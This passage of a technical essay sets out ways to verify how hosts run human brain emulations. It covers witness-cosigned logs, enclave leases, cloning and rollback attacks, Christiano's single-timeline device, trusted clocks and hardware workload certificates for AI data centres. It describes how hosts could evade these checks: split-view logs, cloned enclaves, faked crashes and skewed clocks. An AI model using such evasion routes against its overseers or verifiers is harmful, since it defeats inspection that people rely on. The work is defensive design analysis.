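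A history tree reveals changes to the log but can't stop a host from destroying it. In *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, Hicks (2023) argues that logs should be stored independently of the system they describe, because people may need them after the system's operator has closed. This is especially important for an emulation, which could easily outlive the company that runs it.

### Different logs for different readers

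A dishonest host could keep two logs and show them to different parties, which security researchers call a split view. It might show a regulator a log in which emulation A never forked, and show a customer who paid for A's copies a log that includes the fork. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency test, because the regulator and the customer would each compare the log they were shown only with earlier versions of that same log.

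The readers could catch the host by comparing roots, but they may not know one another. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) propose that independent witnesses do this checking. The log's operator sends each witness a checkpoint containing the root, the number of entries, the time and the operator's signature. The witness replies with the latest checkpoint it holds and asks for a consistency proof between the two. It stores the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid, and signs the stored checkpoint when a reader requests it. Readers ignore any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed.

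With four witnesses, of whom at most one is dishonest, readers should require three signatures. If two checkpoints each have three signatures, at least two witnesses signed both, and at least one of those two is honest and would not have signed the later checkpoint without proof that it extended the earlier one. More generally, if up to F of 3F + 1 witnesses may be dishonest, readers need 2F + 1 signatures. A reader who requires every witness to sign is safe as long as one of them is honest, but then one broken or hostile witness can block all new checkpoints.

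Witnesses need few resources. A checkpoint is 112 bytes, and a witness sees none of the entries. In simulations with a 0.1-second delay on every message, Meiklejohn and colleagues found that a new checkpoint reached enough witnesses in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the number of witnesses and how often they were offline. Readers can also require a particular witness's signature. An emulation's log might have a regulator, a rival host, a university and the emulation's own representative as witnesses, and the representative could reject any checkpoint it had not seen. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave open how to replace witnesses safely over time, which would matter for an emulation that ran for decades.

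A public blockchain can serve the same purpose. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) presents a single-operator ledger that uses trusted hardware and a blockchain to stop the operator from showing different versions of the ledger to different users. A log built this way would depend on the blockchain's survival instead of on a group of witnesses.

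### No entry, no next step

Witnesses can show that everyone sees the same log, but they can't tell whether entries are false or missing. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event follows the rules when submitting it. An emulation's host is the operator who controls what reaches the log, and Hicks notes that an operator with this control is the remaining danger when the cryptography is sound.

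Trusted hardware can take this choice away from the host. The emulation's state stays encrypted whenever it is outside protected memory, and only approved software on an attested chip can get the key. The designer writes that software so that it cannot carry out an event until the log contains it. A fork would go like this:

1. The host asks for a second instance of the emulation.
2. The software stops at the current step, hashes the state, and signs an entry with a key that it keeps in protected memory.
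3. It sends the entry to the log and waits for an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough witness signatures.
4. It checks both, then starts the new instance and resumes the old one.

If the host blocks the message or discards the entry, it gets no second instance, and the first stays stopped. The host therefore can't leave an event out of the log and keep the mind running. It also can't forge the reply, because it doesn't have the witnesses' keys.

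Waiting for witnesses at every step would be far too slow. An emulation at ordinary speed might compute 1,000 steps a second, and a wait of 0.3 seconds at each step would cut that to about three. A practical version would let the software run for a fixed number of steps, called a lease, before it has to log its progress and get permission for more. Forks, rewinds and planned erasures would still have to wait for their own log entries. The lease should be measured in steps rather than time, because the host may control the clock. A command that bundles many steps together must not run past the end of the lease.

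An emulation running at ordinary speed with leases of 60,000 one-millisecond steps would log its progress once a minute and reach a million entries in just under two years. At a speed ratio of 20, each lease would last three seconds, about as long as the slowest delay in the simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues. The software would have to request each new lease well before the old one ran out, or use longer leases. It should also pick a new random number every time it starts and accept only leases that include that number. Otherwise, the host could restart the emulation from an earlier state and reuse an old lease to run the same minute again unrecorded.

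The rule does not cover everything a host can do. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing is not designed to keep a machine available, so a host can always cut the power. The software cannot log that pause, so the verifier can only infer it from the missing progress entries. The host can also copy the encrypted file on its disks without involving the software, so the log can record each time a chip gets the key to a state but not each time someone copies the file. Preventing a host from starting the same enclave twice from the same saved data needs separate defences.

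The rule also lets any two of the four witnesses stop the emulation by refusing to sign. An ordinary network failure would stop it too, and a host that wanted to pause the emulation could blame the network. Longer leases reduce this danger but leave longer stretches of running time without a progress entry. At ordinary speed, a lease of several hours seems better, because forks would still need their own entries.

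### What one entry contains

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a register in which companies record the AI systems they use, with hashes in place of private fields. This is a useful model for the log entries. The table applies it to the fork at hour 6 of the example day above, when instance A became A, B and C and all three sped up to a ratio of 20.

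| Field | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 372 | Everyone |
| Event | Fork | Everyone |
| Parent and children | Random labels for A, B and C | Everyone |
| Step number | 21,600,000 | Everyone |
| Speed ratio | 1 before, 20 after | Everyone |
| Clock time | 06:00:00, with its source | Everyone |
| State | Hash of A's state at the split | Hash only |
| Inputs | Hash of everything A received since its last entry | Hash only |
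| Authority | Hash of the order, contract or consent that allowed the fork | Hash only |
| Software and chip | Hash of the attestation report | Hash only |
| Previous entry for A | Its hash | Everyone |
| Signature | Made with the key in protected memory | Everyone |

A plain hash would not hide the authority field. If there were only five possible reasons for a fork, anyone could hash all five and see which one matched. Reilly's solution is to add a salt, a long random number that the host keeps secret:

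c = H(field name, salt, value)

The log holds only c. To reveal one field to a court, the host hands over that field's salt and value, and the court recomputes c. The other fields stay private. If everyone who holds the salt and value destroys them, nobody can recover the field, but the log still passes every test.

Reilly requires a new salt for every field. If an emulation's state and input hashes followed this rule, two identical runs would get different hashes, and a reader who accepts Unification could not see that they matched. Using one secret salt for all of an emulation's states and another for all of its inputs would let readers find matching runs while making it hard to guess what the emulation saw.

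At an assumed 10 gigabytes a second, one chip would need 28 hours to hash a human-sized state of one petabyte. If 5,500 chips each hashed their own share and combined the results in a tree, it would take about 18 seconds. During that time, the emulation would have to pause or the chips would need room for a second copy.

Hicks warns that an operator allowed to remove private details can abuse this to hide other information. The attested software should therefore compute the hashes itself, and the emulation's representative should hold a copy of the salts and values, so that the host cannot destroy the only proof of why it made a fork. The representative must also be able to find every entry about the emulation. Hicks cites earlier research that identified two general threats to transparency: letting the powerful choose what to publish, and keeping people from finding the records about themselves.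 An emulation whose host relays all its messages is especially vulnerable to the second threat.

Even a correctly recorded entry can contain a false statement if the host supplied it. Reilly accepts that a register "cannot detect a determined liar" and can only preserve what the liar said and when. In the fork entry, the attested software counts the steps and hashes the state itself, so the host has little opportunity to falsify either. But the software can't verify that a consent form is genuine.

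### Workload certificates for AI data centres

The closest detailed proposal for current hardware concerns international agreements on AI. Baker and colleagues want countries to be able to check what their rivals do with large numbers of AI chips without seeing those rivals' trade secrets. One of their proposals is a hardware-backed workload certificate, a signed record of a job that a chip has run.

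When a data centre loads a job, it declares whether the job will train an AI model or use one, and where in memory it will store the model and data. Approved system software, which the chip checks at startup, compares the declaration with the code and with what the chip does. The software can then test whether the model meets the agreed rules, or sign a record so that an inspector can test this later. The inspector could work inside a protected area too, and learn only whether the model passed.

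Baker and colleagues offer several ways to catch a data centre that hides certificates, which could also reveal missing entries in an emulation's log:

- Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has made in storage that the data centre can't reset. If a chip answers a fresh challenge with 412 and the inspector has 411, one is missing.
- Each certificate states how much computing time the job used. If 1,000 chips ran all day, their certificates should add up to about 24,000 chip-hours, and a total of 21,000 would leave 3,000 to explain.
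- Chips send in their certificates regularly and lose some of their functions if no receipt comes back in time. Baker and colleagues call this offline licensing, and it is the nearest published relative of the rule that an emulation cannot continue until the log has its entry.

A data centre could mix approved chips with others that keep no records. To guard against this, approved chips could be designed to work only with chips that have a certificate from the inspector, or the main processor could list every chip it used. A human emulation would need thousands of chips at once, so its log would need the same protection.

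Baker's software must determine from unfamiliar code whether a job is what the data centre claims. An emulation's logging software has a much simpler task because the program it runs is already identified, but it can't recognise an emulation that the host runs as something else. To detect such an emulation, a verifier would need checks like Baker's on every job in the data centre.

Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, so a small hidden job matters little to them. A log of digital minds must also cover small jobs, because even one hidden instance of a person matters a great deal. A human emulation would currently be nearly as conspicuous as a large AI training run, but better chips would make it easier to hide among other work.

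Much of this machinery does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip checks pose "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges", and expect determined states to get around them until research improves. Chip attestation and confidential computing are already on sale, but Aarne (2025) describes them in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* as a patchwork that lacks precise standards and that nobody has yet extended to a whole data centre.

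*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms for readiness and finds that reliable on-chip meters still need basic development. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults and firmware can access them, so they are poor evidence when the owner is hostile. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper meters and another four years to install enough of them. Even then, a meter would record nothing about a stored copy that nobody runs.

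## Showing that only one copy is running

Requiring a log entry before each step of an emulation works only if each chain of entries belongs to one running instance. A host that controls the machine can get around this by restarting the emulation's enclave from an earlier saved state, which security researchers call a rollback attack. It can also clone the enclave by starting the same software twice from the same saved state. The standard defence against rollback attacks often fails to stop cloning.

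### Why a counter catches a rewind but not a clone

An enclave loses the contents of its protected memory when it stops, so it has to give its state to the host for storage. It encrypts the state first so the host can't read or alter it, but the host can keep every old version. If the host supplies Monday's file on Friday, the file decrypts correctly because it is genuine. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) points out that the enclave can't solve this by remembering a hash of its latest state, because the hash would be lost with the rest of its memory.

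The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in permanent hardware storage that can go up but never down. Suppose the counter is at 41. Before saving its state, the enclave raises the counter to 42 and includes that number in the encrypted file. When the enclave restarts, it compares the file's number with the counter and rejects any file marked 41 or lower.

Intel gave each of its early SGX enclaves up to 256 of these counters. The newer Intel and AMD processors that protect whole virtual machines have none, according to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025). An emulation would probably need the newer kind of processor, so its designer would have to add a separate security chip or use a counter service elsewhere on the network.

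A counter does not detect cloning, because if the host starts two enclaves while the counter reads 42 and gives both the file marked 42, each finds that the numbers match. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) describes the result with the same kind of equation used to run an emulation, S1 = F(S0, I1). One enclave starts at S0 and receives inputs I1 and I2. The other also starts at S0 but receives I3, and reaches a state the first never had. The two enclaves have to overlap, because if the host waited until the first had saved its new state and raised the counter, the second would have to continue from that state, and there would be only one history.

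Clones can also defeat the counter when they save. Briongos and Soriente demonstrated this on BI-SGX, an open-source system for computing on private data, after adding a counter that other researchers had recommended as a fix. The software raised the counter with one command and read it with another. With the counter at 42, the attackers started two clones and paused the first one to raise it until the other had raised it too. Both clones then read 44 and saved valid files marked 44. If the clones had been emulations, the host would have had two versions of the same period of one person's life, with nothing to mark either as false. A single command that raised the counter and returned a different number to each caller would prevent the duplicate files, but both clones would still be running.

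### How often designers overlook cloning

In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 SGX applications from two public lists to find out how common this weakness is. They left out libraries, frameworks and projects without documentation. For each application, they studied the published design and checked whether it saved state outside the enclave. They counted an application as vulnerable only if rewinding or cloning it would let an attacker gain something beyond putting it out of action.

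Fourteen of the 72 applications were open to cloning. Eleven of those had no protection against rewinding or cloning. The other three used monotonic counters, which stopped only rewinding. Seven of the 14 never saved any state, so an attacker had nothing to rewind but could still start a second instance and connect different users to each. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable. They are the applications most like an emulation, because they hold a large state that keeps changing. The count comes mainly from reading designs, so it is evidence of how often designers forget about cloning and doesn't measure how often anyone exploits it.

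Eleven of the 72 relied on a trusted third party, usually a blockchain, to prevent both attacks. One application, Proof of Luck, takes the cruder approach of reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which prevents a clone from getting one but also blocks every other program from using them.

Briongos and Soriente's own remedy, CloneBuster, lets an enclave look for clones without outside help. The enclave puts its own data in certain slots of the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory that programs on the chip share, and repeatedly times reading it back. A clone runs the same software, so it uses the same slots, which pushes the first enclave's data out and slows the reads. On a test server, the best settings scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms. CloneBuster slowed the protected program by at most 4 per cent.

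These results don't carry over well to emulations. CloneBuster can detect a clone only on the same machine. That suits SGX, which by default ties saved data to one machine. But a host would need to be able to move an emulation between machines, and a human emulation would fill hundreds of them. False alarms would also be a problem. With one of the better settings, between 0.2 and 2 per cent of checks raised an alarm when there was no clone. Briongos and Soriente run the check only during critical operations, such as the moment between raising a counter and saving. An emulation would need to be checked all the time, and if it halted at every alarm it would hardly run. Finally, they designed CloneBuster to resist an intruder who has taken over the operating system, but they assume that the cloud company is honest about its processors, and a verifier can't assume that about an emulation's host.

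### Crashes and repairs

A counter can make an ordinary power cut look like an attack. Suppose the enclave raises the counter from 42 to 43, and the power fails before the new state reaches the disk. After the restart, the counter reads 43 but the newest file is marked 42, as if the host had supplied an old one. Brandenburger and colleagues note that the enclave can't distinguish the two cases. A payment system would need a call to its administrator, but an emulation's only surviving state would be unusable until someone had the authority to override the counter.

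Saving the file before raising the counter would avoid this, but the host could then cut the power just before the counter moved, restart from the old state and run the same period again with different inputs, as often as it liked. A safer method is to save the next batch of inputs, record their hash in permanent hardware storage, and only then compute. After a crash, the enclave repeats the same batch and reaches the same state. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that this recovery works only for programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. An emulation would meet that condition if the log included any random numbers among the inputs. However, the emulated person would live through the repeated batch a second time without remembering the first.

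The host may have a good reason to rewind, for example if faulty hardware has corrupted the emulation's latest state. Burke and colleagues built a system called REBOUND for cases like this. A separate protected program, the reference monitor, handles every change of state. Anyone who wants a rewind must request it openly, and the monitor checks the request against a policy before carrying it out and recording it in a tamper-evident log. The monitor also includes the history of earlier versions in each newly sealed state, so that a dishonest host can't show an administrator an outdated list and trick them into restoring a version that the policy now forbids.

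In tests on software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to simple jobs and under 5 per cent to complex ones. A software release is tiny compared with an emulation, so we can infer little from these figures about how long rewinding an emulation would take. In REBOUND, the policy sets who may approve a rewind. For an emulation, the policy should probably require approval from the emulation's representative, since a rewind destroys memories.

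### Moving without leaving a copy behind

Each counter belongs to a particular machine, and *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) describes how a host can exploit this to run two copies of an enclave. The host starts the enclave on machine 1 and has it save a file marked 1 while the counter reads 1. The host then moves the enclave to machine 2, where it continues with a different counter. Machine 1 still has the file, and its counter still reads 1, so the host can restart the enclave there while the other copy runs on machine 2.

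Permanently marking the enclave as gone on machine 1 would stop this attack. But it would also prevent the enclave from ever coming back, because machine 1 can't distinguish a legitimate return from a clone. Alder and colleagues therefore use a special enclave on each machine to move the counters with the saved data.

Brandenburger and colleagues argue that moving a counter always requires a trusted administrator to read its last value on the old machine and set it on the new one, which is impossible if the old machine is dead. Their scheme uses no counters. Each user of the enclave keeps the number and hash of the last reply they received and sends both with their next request. If these don't match the enclave's records, the enclave halts. A host can still run two clones undetected as long as it never lets a user of one reach the other. Users can discover this by comparing their records,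 but the scheme assumes that they trust one another, which a regulator, a paying customer and an emulation's family might not.

Later designs leave less for an administrator to do. Intel (2025) specifies a procedure for moving a protected virtual machine between computers so that only one can run it at a time. The old computer pauses the virtual machine and issues a start token, which cryptographically guarantees that the old computer won't run it any more. The new computer can't run it without this token. If the move fails, the new computer can issue an abort token, which guarantees that it won't run the virtual machine, and the old one may then resume it. Both computers have to be working during the move, and Intel doesn't support snapshots stored for later, so the procedure would suit moving an emulation but not backing it up.

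*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) presents TALOS, a system in which a trusted party checks each machine's keys and migration software only once, when the machine joins. After that, the machines move programs among themselves and block unauthorised clones. The verifier doesn't have to trust anyone to supervise each move, but must trust the chip maker and whoever admitted the machines.

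### Christiano's single timeline

The closest thing to a published design for emulations is *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano wants to prevent unauthorised copying and rewinding rather than record them. The proposal begins by giving the emulation a virtual home that it controls, then scrambling the two together using indistinguishability obfuscation. The scrambled program still works, but the host can't usefully look inside it. Formally, the technique guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one was scrambled.

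The scrambled program includes a controller with a secret key. At each step, the controller:

1. checks its own signature on the encrypted state that the host supplies;
2. decrypts the state and computes the next one from the host's input;
3. encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it to the host with any output.

The host can't read or edit the emulation's mind, but it can still save the emulation's state and try a billion different inputs until one produces the response the host wants. Christiano says that no program on an ordinary computer can prevent this by itself. The proposal therefore adds what Christiano calls "the right to a single timeline", which means that nobody may copy or rewind the emulation without its permission.

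In the main version, this right depends on a small tamper-resistant device with a secret key and a counter, k. When the host presents an input x, the device signs the pair (x, k) and raises k by one. The controller accepts an input only if the device has signed it together with the current step number.

Suppose the emulation has reached step 500, and the host has the device sign "Good morning" with that number. If the host dislikes the reply, it can restore the state from before the greeting, but that state will accept only an input numbered 500. The device has moved on to 501 and won't sign another input as 500, so the host can only send "Good morning" again.

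Christiano's device stops two clones from diverging by numbering every input, so that two clones at step 500, for example, can't receive different inputs. An ordinary monotonic counter can't prevent this because the enclave checks it only when loading or saving a state.

An emulation can authorise a fork by naming the public key of a second device. The new copy then accepts only inputs signed by that device. The manufacturer signs the public key of every device it makes, so the emulation can check that the second device is genuine. The emulation can't force anyone to run the new copy.

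The device only has to count and sign, so it could be much simpler than a processor that protects a whole emulation. A trusted outsider could do the same job over a network, but every new input would then require a round trip to the outsider.

### Simpler devices and quantum keys

Christiano's second version uses devices that do even less. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. The secrets of device n are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1).

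The emulation starts with a list of 100 devices. To move it forward, the host supplies an input and a list of 100 new devices for the next step. The emulation hashes these to get a string of 100 binary digits. For each digit, the host has to produce the matching secret from the corresponding device on the current list. A different input or a different list of new devices would give a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret, which it won't do.

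The scheme uses up 100 devices at every step, so an emulation that took an input every millisecond would need 100,000 a second. Batching the inputs by the minute would reduce this to 144,000 a day, but would make normal conversation with the emulation impossible. A hundred digits is also too few if the host can compute the hash itself. The host could find two inputs with the same string in about 2^50 (a quadrillion) attempts, which is within reach of present computers. Using 256 devices per step would solve that problem but more than double the number consumed.

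The third version replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer, which needn't be trustworthy. It relies on functions that give the same result for two different inputs. A quantum computer can hold a combination of both inputs, but measuring the combination yields only one of them, and finding the other is infeasible. So the combination can act as a secret that the host can't duplicate. Before each step, the controller makes the quantum computer change the secret irreversibly and prove that it has done so. Christiano gives this version "at least 85% odds" of working, but says it needs new ideas and has a much weaker basis than the other two. It would fail against anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run the entire emulation.

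Cryptographers have since made progress on one-shot signatures, a related tool whose signing key is a quantum state that can be used to sign any message, but only one message. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) credits Shmueli and Zhandry with the first construction, also from 2025, and offers a version with a much smaller public key. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the signer needs a quantum computer, but everyone else can check signatures on ordinary computers.

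One-shot signatures could restrict an emulation to a single timeline if each signed message contained both the next input and the public key for the following signature. Because each key can sign only one message, the host would have only one valid way to continue from each step. This application is an inference, and it would be difficult in practice because Shmueli and Zhandry's construction relies on obfuscation and the host would need a new quantum key for every input.

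### The cost of the encryption

Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows a program by a factor of around 10 billion. On hardware that could otherwise run an emulation at ordinary speed, an obfuscated emulation would take about 317 years to experience one second. Christiano does not expect the slowdown to shrink enough for anyone to obfuscate a whole person.

A plan that needs less computation is to obfuscate only the controller and keep the brain simulation encrypted while it runs, using fully homomorphic encryption. Christiano guesses that this could eventually slow a program by a factor of only 100 to 1,000, so a subjective day would take between three months and three years. Alternatively, the controller could check calculations done by an untrusted computer, with a slowdown "closer to 2x than 100x". Christiano would not be surprised if the whole scheme slowed the program by a factor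 of 2, but also thinks that 10 or 10,000 is plausible.

Hardware protection slows software much less than obfuscation does, by at most about 13 per cent in Asad and Grunseid's tests of patched software. A practical design could therefore keep Christiano's signing device but run the emulation in an enclave instead of obfuscating it. The verifier would then have to trust the large processors as well as the small device.

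### Where the single timeline fails

The signing device cannot control copies made before enrolment, when an emulation first comes under its protection, so the original brain scan and any early saved state can run without signed inputs. Christiano says to distribute the protected version and "hopefully destroy any unprotected copies". The host could also enrol the same early state several times, with a different device each time, and each resulting emulation would have a valid single timeline. Christiano mentions this problem for the quantum version, but it applies to the others too.

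Computer security has a similar problem. Briongos and Soriente discuss ROTE and NARRATOR, two systems in which enclaves on several machines keep counters for one another. An attacker who clones the group while it is starting up can later fork any program that relies on it. To prevent this, ROTE uses a trusted administrator and NARRATOR has each machine register on a blockchain.

A public register of enrolled emulations could help, but only a little. If it listed the hash of each emulation's first state, the host could still enrol a second copy by running it for one step first, which would change its hash. Enrolling the emulation during the scan would be better, using an attested scanner that encrypted the data before anyone could copy it. Because scanning destroys the brain, the host could not scan it again. For an emulation that already exists, the verifier would need proof that no earlier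 copy remains, which is much harder to get.

The scheme also depends on the device keeping its key secret. A host that extracted the key could sign any input with any number and run as many timelines as it liked. Devices with two secrets spread this risk, because one broken device affects only one digit of the string. But the host chooses which devices to list, so a host that broke open 100 of them could list only those. Theft of the manufacturer's key would be even more dangerous, because the thief could certify fake devices.

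One reader of the proposal noticed that the controller will accept an old input as long as its signature is valid. Someone with last month's backup and every signed input since could therefore run the backup forward to the present, through the same experiences. The backup is useless without those inputs, and a hostile host is unlikely to hand them over. The reader worried that a scheme meant to protect people from copying would leave them with no dependable backup if the host deleted them.

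Worse, a host could use the same loophole to run a terrible day again and again from its signed inputs. Every run would end in the same state, so the emulation would still have a single timeline. But if Duplication is true, each run would add another day of suffering.

An obfuscated program can't stop its host from restoring a backup and reusing old signatures, because the host supplies all its inputs, including any random numbers. An enclave can, because its chip generates random numbers itself. If signatures had to include a random number that the enclave picks at each start, as leases do, old signatures would no longer work after a restart. Restoring a backup would then require new permission and its own log entry.

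Because the device enforces the rules, a fault in it can harm the person it protects. If the device breaks, nobody can sign the next input, and the emulation stops permanently unless it has already named a replacement device. A log without such a device would let the emulation carry on, but would reveal an unauthorised copy only after the copy had started.

### What a fork leaves in the log

Christiano's device does not publish anything, so a verifier would still need a log. The log described earlier can expose a clone but can't always prevent one, because an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, not that it is the latest entry for that emulation.

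Suppose A's latest entry is number 380. The host starts a clone from A's saved state, and the clone's software generates its own random number and requests a lease. If the host also runs the log, it can add entry 381 for the clone and entry 382 for the original. Both instances get valid proofs and run, but both entries list 380 as A's previous entry, and the log has no fork entry for the split. The host can't hide this by omitting one of the entries, because the instance without an entry would stop when its lease ran out, or never start. Preventing the clone altogether requires something outside the host's control, such as Christiano's device or a trusted counter service, to keep track of A's latest number.

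| What the host did | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Forked A with permission | A fork entry with the authority for it and the key of B's device; later entries for A and B both lead back to it |
| Rewound A with permission | An entry with both step numbers and the authority |
| Cloned A and kept both running | Two entries with the same previous entry, and no fork entry |
| Restarted A after a real crash | A restart entry, and nothing more from the old instance |
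| Faked a crash and let the old instance finish its lease | The same as for a real crash |
| Ran a copy made before enrolment | Nothing |

The faked crash works because a lease allows a certain number of steps, however long they take. The host reports that A has crashed and starts a new instance from the last saved state, while the old instance keeps running until its lease is used up. With four-hour leases, each false report could hide a second copy running for up to four subjective hours. A verifier should therefore count every step left in an abandoned lease as one the emulation may have lived through, and investigate any host that reports unusually many crashes.

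## Measuring pauses and speed

A lease counts steps, not time, so the log looks the same whether the host uses up the lease in minutes or over a year. To calculate the speed ratio (subjective time divided by clock time), a verifier also needs a clock that the host cannot falsify.

### Why the host can always pause

An emulation can't detect a pause from its own state. If the protected software around it runs in an enclave on a recent Intel processor, that software can detect that the host interrupted it, but can't measure how long the interruption lasted (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023, *Triad*).

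Interruptions are also routine. Fernandez and colleagues counted 1,000 in about four seconds on an ordinary Linux server. When they reconfigured the operating system to interrupt as rarely as possible, 1,000 interruptions took over ten minutes, but the enclave still never ran for more than about 1.6 seconds without one. A year-long pause differs from these interruptions only in length.

AMD designed SEV-SNP, its protection for whole virtual machines, on the assumption that the host's software is hostile. But Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the host can still pause and resume the virtual machine at will, or switch it off. A log can therefore reveal a pause but not prevent it. Customers who need a machine to keep running rely on contracts or on spare machines, perhaps at several cloud companies. For an emulation, a spare running at a second company would be a second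 instance of the person, so this remedy conflicts with a single timeline.

### The processor's own counter

Software usually measures short intervals with the processor's timestamp counter, which on recent processors goes up at a fixed rate. Inside a virtual machine, software doesn't see the raw count. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, gives a formula that amounts to

reading = scale × raw count + offset

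Without special protection, the host sets both the scale and the offset. If the host runs an emulation at a ratio of 20 and makes the scale 20 times larger, the counter shows 20 hours for every real hour, and the logging software records a ratio of 1. The host can also hide a half-hour pause from the log by subtracting half an hour from the offset afterward.

AMD's remedy, SecureTSC, keeps the scale and offset in encrypted memory. The host requests a frequency when it launches the virtual machine, but a separate security processor on the chip calculates both numbers, and the host can't change them afterwards. Dadhania notes in *x86/sev*, a Linux patch, that the frequency SecureTSC reports is typically about 0.2 per cent away from the true one. Without correction, the clock would drift by nearly three minutes a day. SecureTSC is also optional, so a verifier would need evidence that the host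 had turned it on.

Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, called TDX, always protects the counter. According to Intel's specification (2025), the count starts at zero when the host creates the virtual machine. The host sets the counter's frequency once, at creation, to between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. Software that assumed the wrong frequency would get every duration wrong, so it should read the frequency from the processor. It should also record the frequency in the log, because Intel does not list it among the facts that a TDX attestation report covers.

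Each time the host resumes the virtual machine, TDX checks that nobody has adjusted the underlying counter. Nakajima (2023) explained to Linux developers in *x86/tdx* that the virtual machine does not start if this check fails. TDX can also supply the date, but Intel warns that the date depends on what the host entered and that software must not trust it.

With either protection, the counter keeps going while the virtual machine is paused. The logging software would detect a jump in the count between one step and the next, and could record it. The counter is less useful after a power cut, because the host has to create a new virtual machine whose count is unrelated to the old one's. Both protections guard mainly against the host's software, but an emulation's host also owns the circuit board and might tamper with the signal that drives the counter.

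*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, a toolkit for cars and small devices. Keyfort has two clocks. One counts the time since the device last restarted. The other counts only the time the enclave spends running. Whenever the enclave stops, trusted firmware adds the length of that run to a total. Wilde and colleagues have in mind car features that the maker bills by use, where an owner might want to under-report that use.

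The difference between Keyfort's two clocks would give the total time an emulation spent paused. If the first clock advanced by 60 minutes and the second by 30, the emulation was paused for 30 minutes. To measure speed, the log would also need the step count, because a host could slow the chip down so that the emulation ran for a full hour but computed half as many steps as usual.

### Clocks that check one another

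Intel's older SGX enclaves have no trusted clock of their own, and in 2020 Intel deprecated the function that used to supply one. Several research groups have tried to replace it with enclaves that compare their clocks over a network.

Fernandez and colleagues built Triad, a system that uses three enclaves on different machines. Each enclave keeps time with its processor's counter, and checks the counter's rate by timing how long the processor takes to do simple additions. After an interruption, an enclave stops giving out the time until it has requested the time from another enclave. The interrupted enclave adopts that time if it is later than its own. Otherwise, it moves its own clock forward by the smallest possible amount. The enclaves request the time from an outside server only when all three have been interrupted at once. In a sample run, the three clocks had average errors of under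 half a millisecond, though the worst single error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues did not test Triad under attack.

Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) tested Triad, a protocol for keeping trusted time in secure hardware, in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. Triad's code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description. Even without an attack, its clocks drifted by 110 to 210 millionths of a second per second, roughly ten times the limit in the usual internet time standard.

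The attack exploits how each enclave measures its counter's speed. The enclave sends the time server some messages to be answered at once and others to be answered after one second, then compares the counts. The messages are encrypted, but an attacker who controls the machine can tell the two kinds apart by how long the answers take. Bettinger and colleagues delayed only the one-second answers, by a tenth of a second. The enclave then treated 1.1 seconds' worth of counting as one second, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. When they delayed only the immediate answers, the clock gained 113 milliseconds every second. The fast clock also pushed the honest machines' clocks forward, because Triad's enclaves always adopt the later time.

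A host using the fast clock could run an emulation at a ratio of 1.11 and log a ratio of 1. The slow clock would log a true ratio of 1 as 1.1, which would benefit a host that had promised a minimum speed.

Their follow-up system, which Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026) present in *TriHaRd*, closes these holes in several ways:

- Each enclave measures its counter against the time server over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so a short delay matters much less.
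- Enclaves can confirm one another's clocks but never change them.
- An enclave rechecks its clock with the others at least every 1.5 seconds or so, even if the host never interrupts it.
- If the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption, the enclave treats it as a possible attack.

On separate machines, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within a millisecond of the correct time. In tests on one machine, they drifted by at most about 0.3 microseconds per second and were available about 99.98 per cent of the time. When Bettinger and colleagues attacked one of the three enclaves on that machine by slowing its clock, its error stayed under 130 microseconds, but it was available only 60 per cent of the time. An enclave with a fast clock soon failed its checks and stopped giving the time at all.

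Two of TriHaRd's assumptions fit an emulation badly. The first is that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, whereas an emulation's host may own every machine in the building. To meet this condition, some of the enclaves would have to be on other people's premises, but the checks work best over the short delays within one data centre. The second is that the attacker wants the clock to stay available, but a host that wants to pause an emulation doesn't care if the clock stops too.

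### Two bounds on speed

A log does not need a continuous clock if it shows that certain steps came after one outside event and before another. This method is an inference from existing tools.

The first event is the release of a random number. Suppose an independent organisation publishes a long, unpredictable number at noon, and the protected software feeds it into the emulation at step n. That step can't have happened before noon, and neither can any later step, because each state depends on the one before. If the simulated neurons include some random noise, the software could use the number to help generate it, so the number need not disturb the person.

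The second event is a witness's signature. The software hashes the state after step n, logs the hash and sends the new checkpoint to the witness, who countersigns it three seconds after noon. Step n and every earlier step must have happened by then, since nobody can hash a state before computing it.

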